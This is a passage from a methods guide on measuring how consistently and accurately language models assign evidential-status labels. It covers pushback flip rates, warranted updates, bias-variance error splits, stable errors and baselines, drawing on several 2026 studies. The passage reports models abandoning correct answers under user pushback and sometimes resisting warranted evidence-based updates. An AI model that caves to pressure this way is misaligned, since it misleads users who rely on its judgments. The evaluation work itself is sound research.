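These effect sizes come from moral verdicts with two options, so they may differ for evidential-status labels, which have three. The advice to vary the pushback and subtract a control doesn't depend on the effect sizes.

### Lost and recovered labels

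When each claim has a reference label, the evaluator can also count how many label changes corrected an error and how many introduced one. Suppose a model labels 100 claims and gets 60 right at first. The evaluator replays each conversation once with pushback and once without.

| | With pushback | Matched control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right label became wrong | 18 | 6 |
| Wrong label became right | 10 | 3 |
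| Wrong label became the other wrong label | 4 | 3 |
| All flips | 32 | 12 |
| Labels right at the end | 52 | 57 |
| Lost (share of the 60 right labels) | 30% | 10% |
| Recovered (share of the 40 wrong labels) | 25% | 7.5% |

When the model is asked again without pushback, 12% of its labels flip and accuracy falls from 60% to 57%. With pushback, 32% flip and accuracy falls to 52%. Pushback therefore adds 20 percentage points to the flip rate and accounts for 5 of the 8 points of lost accuracy. The other 3 are lost just from asking again.

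A much better model could have the same flip rate. If pushback had corrected 24 wrong labels, made 4 right labels wrong, and switched another 4 from one wrong label to the other, the flip rate would still be 32%, but accuracy would have risen to 80%.

Lost and recovered rates aren't directly comparable with each other either, because a right label that changes always becomes wrong, while a wrong label that changes can become either the right label or the other wrong one. In the example, 30% of the right labels and 35% of the wrong ones changed, so the model was about equally likely to change either kind.

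Reporting the share of flips that were harmful is also misleading. In *Jagged Judges*, 56% to 63% of the flips under scripted challenges moved away from the correct verdict, as did 70% under the adaptive persuader. But if 60% of a judge's two-way verdicts are initially right, and it flips right and wrong verdicts at the same rate, 60% of its flips will be harmful. The 56% to 63% could therefore largely reflect the judges' initial accuracy. Dividing harmful flips by the number of labels that were initially right, and helpful flips by the number that were initially wrong, avoids this problem.

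Two studies from 2026 report such separate rates, with very different results. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and then pushed back without naming another answer. The models lost 41.8% and 43.1% of their correct answers and corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. These figures don't subtract the rate at which answers change under a neutral repeat.

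In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 open-weight models on about 42,000 factual questions. The user always named an answer, which was sometimes wrong. The rates below are averages over the models and nine topics.

| Model's answer without an opinion | User names the correct answer | User names a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 4.5% become wrong | 19.5% become wrong |
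| Wrong | 52.8% become correct | 9.6% become correct |

In this single-turn test, the opinion came in the same message as the question, so the models had not yet given an answer, and the rates may differ in a real conversation. Still, the comparison suggests that recovery depends mainly on whether the user supplies the right answer, as Tran also found. If the user's pushback always names the correct label, a model that merely complies will appear to be good at correcting itself. The user should therefore name the correct label in some conversations and a wrong one in others.

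A model can also recover by checking its work. SycoLens includes arithmetic problems, which have correct answers. When presented with the opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more readily than correct ones (by 51 points), and it often redid the calculation in writing. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones (by about 17 points), mostly without showing new work.

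When a user pushes back, some models withdraw their answer without giving another, which Aamir and Bin Adil count separately as "abandoning" it. Llama-3.2-1B did this in 8.2% of conversations and Qwen2.5-1.5B in 1.4%. Models also tend to mention the old answer while giving it up, as in "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus." If Mars is correct, a program that only searches for the correct answer would count that reply as unchanged. On this data, such a program put the rate at which the models gave way about 18 and 24 points too low. This is another reason to ask for the label on a fixed last line.

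### When the label should change

The constant model from the ten-claim example would pass every pushback test but fail whenever a user presented real evidence. The evaluator has to test both situations, and a plain flip count doesn't distinguish label changes caused by pushback from those caused by evidence.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) demonstrates this with a benchmark of 500 simulated conversations. One rule in the benchmark requires the model to keep a well-supported position when the user merely insists, gets upset or cites their status. Another requires it to revise the position when new facts warrant it. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna on the 55 conversations written for the second rule, in which the user presents valid new evidence partway through, and applied SYCON's flip count.

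| | Passed by the FIGS judge | Failed by the FIGS judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SYCON counts a flip (25) | 14 | 11 |
| SYCON counts no flip (30) | 21 | 9 |

The flip count flagged 25 of the 55 conversations. The judge, another language model, found that GPT-5.6 Luna had correctly revised its position in 14 of them. The judge failed the other 11 for reasons unrelated to the change. In most of the 21 conversations where the model didn't flip and the judge found no fault, the first answer was already right and the evidence gave no reason to change it. SYCON normally assigns the model a position, but Pulipaka and colleagues had to use the model's first answer, so this tests flip counting in general more than SYCON as intended.

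The FIGS judge never flagged any of eight frontier models for refusing a warranted update. In other tests, models often did refuse. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, gave smaller open-weight models a text that supported one answer while the user asserted another. In the case they highlight, the model followed the text 44.0% of the time and the user 22.5% of the time. However, the texts were deliberately false, and the researchers used only questions the model had first answered correctly, so a model might be right to distrust such a text outside a test.

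To score warranted updates, the evaluator gives each turn its own reference label, Ref(*i*, *t*), based on all the evidence in the conversation so far. For the claim about microbes on Europa, an invented sequence could look like this:

| Turn | What the user adds | Reference label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing | Speculative |
| 2 | Insists that the claim is established | Speculative |
| 3 | A news article in which an astronomer hopes to find life there | Speculative |
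| 4 | Reports from two probes that found living cells, confirmed by several independent laboratories | Established |
| 5 | New analyses that attribute the cells to contamination from Earth, which the original teams dispute | Contested |
| 6 | Insists that the claim is established | Contested |

A model that follows the evidence perfectly changes its label twice. Scoring by the number of flips would penalize both changes and give a perfect score to a model that answered "speculative" six times.

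The people who assign these labels should read the added documents and apply the same definitions as before. The prompt should tell the model to treat the documents as genuine, because otherwise it may reasonably discount a discovery that is absent from its training data. Some documents should strengthen the claim, some weaken it, and some, like the news article, should not affect the label. Without the last kind, a model could score well by changing its label whenever the user pastes in a document.

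The evaluator can then report two rates:

- the share of turns with a new reference label at which the model adopts that label
- the share of turns with an unchanged reference label at which the model changes its label anyway, split into changes that make the label right and changes that make it wrong

The first rate should include only conversations in which the model's label was right just before the evidence appeared. If a model had called the Europa claim "established" from the start, it would match the reference label at turn 4 without responding to the evidence. He and colleagues apply a similar rule, and they don't count a change to a different wrong answer as an update.

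They also test pressure and evidence together, which suits a three-label scale. If the model first labels a claim "speculative", the user insists on "established" and the new evidence supports "contested", the next label shows whether the model kept its old answer, followed the user or followed the evidence.

New evidence needs its own matched control, because any added text might change the label. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) uses a passage that hints at the same conclusion but contains no relevant facts as the control for evidence. The control for pressure keeps the same person in the conversation but has them favour neither side. Each conversation has four versions, which combine evidence or its control with pressure or its control, so the researchers can measure the effect of evidence with and without pressure, and the effect of pressure with and without evidence.

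Guo and Cui also measure the effect of pressure in two ways, as net movement towards what the user wants and as any change at all. If pushback moves ten labels towards the user's view and ten away from it, the net movement is zero even though twenty labels changed. In some of their tests, models told to resist pressure moved away from what the user wanted, which lowers the net figure without making the answers more stable.

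## Scoring stability together with accuracy

The constant model from the ten-claim example never changes its label on a claim, but seven of its ten labels are wrong. The varying model changes its label on every claim, but three quarters of its answers are right. Reasonable scores differ in which of the two they rank higher.

### Four kinds of accuracy

Faghih and colleagues summarise a model's answers across wordings in several ways. Let *a*(*i*) be the share of claim *i*'s wordings that the model labels correctly.

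- *Average accuracy* is the mean of *a*(*i*) over all claims. It is the chance that a user who asks once, in a randomly chosen wording, gets the right label.
- *Strict accuracy* is the share of claims with *a*(*i*) = 1, meaning that the model labels every wording correctly.
- *Majority accuracy* is the share of claims whose most common label is the reference label. It matters to someone who asks in several wordings and takes a vote.
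- *Best-case accuracy* is the share of claims with *a*(*i*) above 0, meaning that the model labels at least one wording correctly.

| Measure | Constant | Fixed | Varying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pair-level flip rate, all pairs | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Average accuracy | 30% | 70% | 75% |
| Strict accuracy | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| Majority accuracy | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Best-case accuracy | 30% | 70% | 100% |

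The varying model ranks first on three accuracy measures and last on strict accuracy, where even the constant model beats it. It is the better choice for someone who can ask four questions per claim and take a vote, but the fixed model is better for someone who asks once and needs the same answer tomorrow, since its average accuracy is only five points lower.

Strict accuracy falls as the evaluator adds wordings, just as the claim-level flip rate rises. If a model labels each wording correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, its strict accuracy is 81% with four wordings and 60% with ten. Sampling noise also lowers strict accuracy, even if rewording has no effect.

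Faghih and colleagues call the difference between strict and best-case accuracy the "reliability gap", and they interpret best-case accuracy as a sign of information a model has stored but can't always retrieve. This interpretation makes sense for their open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely, but not for a task with three labels, where a program that picks labels at random gets at least one of four wordings right on about 80% of claims (1 − (2/3)⁴).

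### Splitting the error into two parts

Average accuracy already includes a penalty for instability, and the evaluator can calculate how large it is. For one claim, let *p*ₖ be the probability that the model answers with label *k* when the wording is chosen at random. Let *y* be 1 for the reference label and 0 for the other two. The error rate is 1 − *p*ᵣ, where *r* is the reference label. Expanding the squared distance between *y* and *p* gives

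½‖*y* − *p*‖² = ½(1 − 2*p*ᵣ + Σ *p*ₖ²) = (1 − *p*ᵣ) − ½(1 − Σ *p*ₖ²),

and therefore

error = ½‖*y* − *p*‖² + ½(1 − Σ *p*ₖ²).

The first term, the systematic part, measures how far the model's typical behaviour is from the reference label. The second, the instability part, is half the probability that two independent answers differ.

On each claim, the systematic part of the varying model's error is ½(0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.0625 and the instability part is ½(1 − 0.75² − 0.25²) = 0.1875, which add up to its error rate of 0.25. The fixed model's error of 0.30 and the constant model's error of 0.70 are entirely systematic.

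The formula comes from Kohavi and Wolpert's *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions* (1996). They wanted to know how much of a learning algorithm's error comes from its particular training data, so their probabilities are over training sets. Here the probabilities are over wordings and draws instead. *Making Early Predictions of the Accuracy of Machine Learning Applications* (Smith, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2012) restates the terms, including a third for noise in the correct answer, for any number of classes.

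The noise term matters when experts disagree. Suppose 60% of experts call a claim "contested" and 40% call it "speculative", and the model always answers "contested". The model then disagrees with a randomly chosen expert 40% of the time. The noise term accounts for ½(1 − 0.6² − 0.4²) = 0.24 of this, and the other 0.16 counts as systematic error, although no other label would match the experts more often. *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications* criticises the formula for allowing even the best possible classifier to have a non-zero bias.

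Kohavi and Wolpert also warn that plugging observed frequencies into the formula gives biased estimates, because the formula pairs each answer with itself, a problem that also arises with flip rates. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, show that for right and wrong answers from *L* classifiers, the instability part is exactly (*L* − 1)/(2*L*) times the average disagreement between pairs. With four wordings this is 3/8 of the flip rate, which for the varying model is 3/8 × 0.50 = 0.1875. To generalise to wordings outside the test, an evaluator should use half the flip rate instead. For the varying model that is 0.25, so the systematic part is estimated as zero.

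With repeated draws, the instability part can be split further into sampling noise and the effect of wording. Suppose "established" is the correct label in the earlier example, where rewording reverses an 80/20 split between "established" and "contested". The error rate is then 50%, made up of 25 points from systematic error, 16 from sampling noise (half the noise floor) and 9 from the difference between the wordings.

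### Accuracy limits instability, but not the reverse

Two answers to the same claim can differ only if at least one is wrong, so the chance that they differ is at most twice the error rate. A model with 95% average accuracy can therefore have a flip rate of at most 10%. The varying model reaches this limit, with a 25% error rate and a 50% flip rate.

An evaluator can also use the limit to infer a minimum error rate from the flip rate, without reference labels. A flip rate of 12% on valid paraphrases means that at least 6% of the labels are wrong. But a flip rate of zero is compatible with any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

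Srikanth and colleagues illustrate the relationship between consistency and accuracy with three patterns of answers that all have 80% accuracy. They measure consistency as the chance that two wordings of a problem are either both answered correctly or both answered incorrectly. Consistency is 100% if the model gets every wording of four fifths of the problems right and every wording of the rest wrong. If the model instead gets four fifths of the wordings of each problem right, consistency is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, the lowest value possible at that accuracy. A consistency of 70% would be close to the minimum for a model with 80% accuracy, but well above the minimum for one with 50% accuracy. The measure doesn't count a switch from one wrong label to another, so it can miss flips in evidential-status labels.

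### Bias and variance in frontier models

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in a similar way. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question, and on the multiple-choice tests they varied the worked examples in the prompt as well as the random seed. Their main measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of total error that comes from variance. On the two-part split above, error-incoherence would be 75% for the varying model and 0% for the other two.

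The share of variance rose with the length of the models' reasoning. Longer reasoning often goes with harder questions, but the pattern also held among answers to the same question. Answers with more reasoning than the question's median had a higher share of variance and about the same accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models had a lower share on easy questions and a similar or higher share on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest was noisy.

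The share of error that comes from instability needs to appear next to the total error. If a model's error falls from 10% (5 points systematic and 5 from instability) to 4% (1 point systematic and 3 from instability), instability's share rises from 50% to 75%, although both parts have shrunk.

Splitting the error into bias and variance also helps in choosing a remedy. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers per question from o4-mini and averaged the probabilities from groups of answers. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same.

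Taking a majority vote is riskier than averaging. If a model labels a claim correctly 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong label the other 60%, a vote over many answers will nearly always choose the wrong label, raising the error on that claim from 60% to almost 100%. Pedro Domingos's alternative decomposition, which Hägele and colleagues also tried, suits this case better. Its bias is 1 if the most common label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Departures from the most common label reduce the error when the bias is 1 (1 − 0.4 = 0.6 here) and add to it when the bias is 0. Because departures are subtracted for some claims and added for others, the average bias and the average rate of departure don't sum to the average error, and Hägele and colleagues don't compute error-incoherence from this version.

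### Stable errors

A stable error is a wrong label that the model repeats across all or nearly all wordings. Neither flip rates nor a vote can detect one. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) measured how many of GPT 5.5's and Claude Opus 4.5's errors on financial questions are stable.

The researchers took 200 questions from each of four datasets, three of them based on professional exams. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, reordering the options or translating it, and made three variants for each kind of change. One observation is the set of answers to a question and its variants for one kind of change. The researchers scored each observation for consistency from 0 to 1 and counted a score of at least 0.8 as high.

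| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High consistency | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Low consistency | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All 23,170 observations | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

60% of the errors had high consistency, and in 77.7% of those the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. For paraphrases alone the figure was 68.5%. A second model would not have caught many of these errors either. On 4,264 items that both models answered, both were wrong 282 times, compared with about 45 if their errors had been independent.

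Zhang and colleagues also found that the number of consistent errors barely changed when they moved the threshold between 0.6 and 1, and concluded that few of these errors were borderline. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because under their formula for multiple-choice questions, four answers score 0.59 if one differs from the rest, and the next possible score is 1. A threshold of 0.8 therefore requires unanimity, and moving it within that range can't change the count for these questions. The observations also overlap heavily, because at most 800 questions produced all 23,170 of them, so one misunderstood question can appear as an error many times.

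### What an unstable label reveals

The same table contains good evidence that stability is informative about accuracy. Inconsistent answers were wrong 33.7% of the time, nearly six times as often as consistent ones (5.8%), for an odds ratio of 8.2. The share of errors that were consistent, 60%, is high mainly because about 90% of all observations were consistent. If consistency were unrelated to accuracy, about 90% of the errors would have been consistent too.

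Keeping only the consistent answers would reduce the error rate by a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%, but most of the errors would remain.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found a similar pattern in agents that search for documents and then answer a question. Four models each attempted 200 questions ten times, with identical inputs. Mehta counted the different action sequences each agent took on each question. Accuracy was 82% to 87%, depending on the model, on questions with at most two sequences, and 41% to 65% on questions with four or more.

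Part of this gap exists because hard questions produce both errors and inconsistency. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the association remained for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, but disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A stability score may therefore mostly identify hard claims, which still helps someone decide which labels to check by hand.

Mehta also compared two ways of combining the answers from three runs. Taking the majority answer raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed gave 87% to 88% accuracy for three of the models, a gain of 6 to 14 points, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gain was about 1 point.

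Claude, the most accurate model, had the largest share of stable errors. It behaved consistently in 61% of the cases where its majority answer was wrong, compared with 25% for Llama. As a model becomes more stable, repetition reveals a smaller share of its remaining errors.

Some apparent stable errors are scoring mistakes. Mehta examined 52 cases in which a model was consistently marked wrong on a hard question, and about 30% were correct answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". An outdated reference label would likewise make a correct evidential-status label look like a stable error, so stable errors are worth checking for mistakes in the reference labels. Reviewers should recheck them alongside an equal number of claims that the model labelled correctly, without knowing which are which, because rechecking only the disagreements can raise the model's score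 but never lower it.

### Ways to report the result

The evaluator sorts claims into **four quadrants** by whether the label is stable and whether it is right. For unstable claims, "right" can refer to the majority label. The constant model has three stable right claims and seven stable wrong ones, and the fixed model has seven and three. All ten of the varying model's claims are unstable with the right majority. The main advantage is that a reader can look up the individual stable errors. The weakness is that the results depend on the threshold for stability. If three matching labels out of four count as stable, all ten of the varying model's claims move to "stable and right".

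Zhang and colleagues propose reporting three figures with any agreement-based filter: the error rate among the answers it accepts, the share of all errors that are consistent, and the share of those consistent errors in which every answer is identical. They also recommend estimating the number of consistent errors from a small labelled sample before using such a filter in a new subject. For example, if a model labels 900 of 1,000 claims stably, and experts find 12 errors in a random 100 of the 900, there are probably about 108 stable errors.

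Strict accuracy counts a claim as correct only if the model labels it correctly in every draw of every wording. It is the best single number for a reader who wants to know how many claims the model labels correctly regardless of phrasing. A model can't raise it by being consistently wrong or only sometimes right. But it scores a claim with three correct labels out of four the same as a claim with none, so it doesn't show whether the failed claims are unstable or consistently wrong. It also can't be interpreted without the number of wordings and draws.

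The two-part error splits the average error exactly into an instability part and a systematic part. Averaging several answers can reduce the instability part, while reducing the systematic part requires a better model, better evidence or clearer definitions. However, the split is harder to explain, and the name "systematic" can mislead. For example, the varying model has a systematic part of 0.0625 on the four wordings tested, even though its majority label is right on every claim.

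A leaderboard or an automated training run needs a single score, which could combine accuracy with stability. The table shows three ways to combine them, with stability defined as 1 minus the pair-level flip rate.

| Composite of average accuracy and stability | Constant | Fixed | Varying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

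The mean of accuracy and stability ranks a model that calls everything "contested" above one that varies its labels but is right three quarters of the time. A weighted mean reverses that order only if accuracy gets more than about 53% of the weight, and the data can't determine the right weight. All three composites also penalise instability twice, because instability already lowers average accuracy. If only one number is possible, strict accuracy or the average loss from errors is easier to defend, since each has a meaning outside the formula.

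### When some errors are worse than others

Calling a speculative claim "established" can lead a reader to act on almost no evidence, while calling an established claim "contested" may only make the reader spend an hour checking it. The evaluator can account for this difference by assigning a penalty to each combination of reference label and model label, then averaging the penalties over all answers.

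Suppose the penalty is 1 point for most errors, 3 for labeling a contested claim "established", and 5 for labeling a speculative claim "established". The constant model makes seven 1-point errors, so its average penalty is 0.7 per claim. The fixed model makes three errors, two of which are labeling contested claims "established", so its total is 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 and its average is also 0.7. The varying model's average is 0.4.

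If the fixed model had labeled claim 10 "established" instead of "contested", its accuracy would still be 70% and its flip rate would still be zero, but its average penalty would rise to 1.1.

The evaluator should get the error penalties from the people who will use the labels, and fix them before seeing any results. If the penalty for overstatement is high, a model could improve its score by avoiding "established" even where the evidence supports it. Reporting ordinary accuracy for each reference label reveals this. The two-part formula above doesn't apply when the penalties are unequal, but the average penalty is as easy to compute as average accuracy.

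### Baselines that ignore the claims

A score means little unless the reader knows what a program could score without reading the claims. Two such baseline programs are enough for most purposes.

A constant labeller gives every claim the same label, so its strict, average and majority accuracy are equal. In the ten-claim example, that accuracy is 50% if the label is always "established", 30% if "contested" and 20% if "speculative". The fixed model's 70% strict accuracy is therefore only 20 points above the best constant labeller. This comparison also guards against overrating models that collapsed onto one grade, as the clinical ones did.

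The best constant label depends on the score. With the penalties above, always answering "established" has an average penalty of 1.9, compared with 0.8 for "speculative" and 0.7 for "contested". The fixed model looked clearly better than a constant labeller on accuracy, but its average penalty is no lower than that of the best constant labeller.

A labeller that chooses among the three labels with equal probability has an average accuracy of 33% and a flip rate of 67%. With four wordings, its strict accuracy is about 1% and its best-case accuracy is 80%, so this baseline is much harder to beat on best-case accuracy than on strict accuracy.

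Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies for the three reference labels, removes the advantage of guessing the most common label. A model that gives every claim the same label scores 33%. The fixed model is right on all the established claims, one of the three contested claims and one of the two speculative claims, so it scores 61%. The varying model is right on 75% of the answers for each label, so it scores 75%.

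### A sample report

A report on the three example models could start by stating that each model labelled ten claims (five established, three contested and two speculative) in four wordings each, with one draw per wording, on the first turn only, and with no refusals or unreadable answers. It would then give the results next to the best score a labeller could get by giving every claim the same label.

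| Result | Constant | Fixed | Varying | Best constant labeller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pair-level flip rate, all pairs | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Average accuracy | 30% | 70% | 75% | 50% |
| Strict accuracy | 30% | 70% | 0% | 50% |
| Majority accuracy | 30% | 70% | 100% | 50% |
| Balanced accuracy | 33% | 61% | 75% | 33% |
| Claims stable and right | 3 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Claims stable and wrong | 7 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
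| Claims unstable, majority right | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Claims unstable, majority wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error rate among stable claims | 70% | 30% | No stable claims | 50% |
| Systematic part of the error | 70 points | 30 points | 6.25 points | 50 points |
| Instability part of the error | 0 points | 0 points | 18.75 points | 0 points |
| Average cost per answer | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The best constant labeller answers "established" in every row except the last, where it answers "contested".

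Below the table, the report should list the stable errors by claim, with the reference label for each. For the fixed model, these errors are on claims 7, 8 and 10. Readers will then know to distrust the model's "established" label, which is wrong on two of the seven claims that receive it.

Accuracy scores based on so few claims need intervals. Seven right out of ten is compatible with a true strict accuracy from about 35% to 93%, so these data can't establish that the fixed model beats the best constant labeller.

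The report should also have lines for the noise floor, for rewrites that should change the label, and for right answers lost and wrong ones recovered after pushback. In this example, all three would read "not measured". Because the example samples each wording only once, sampling noise could account for all 18.75 points of the varying model's instability.
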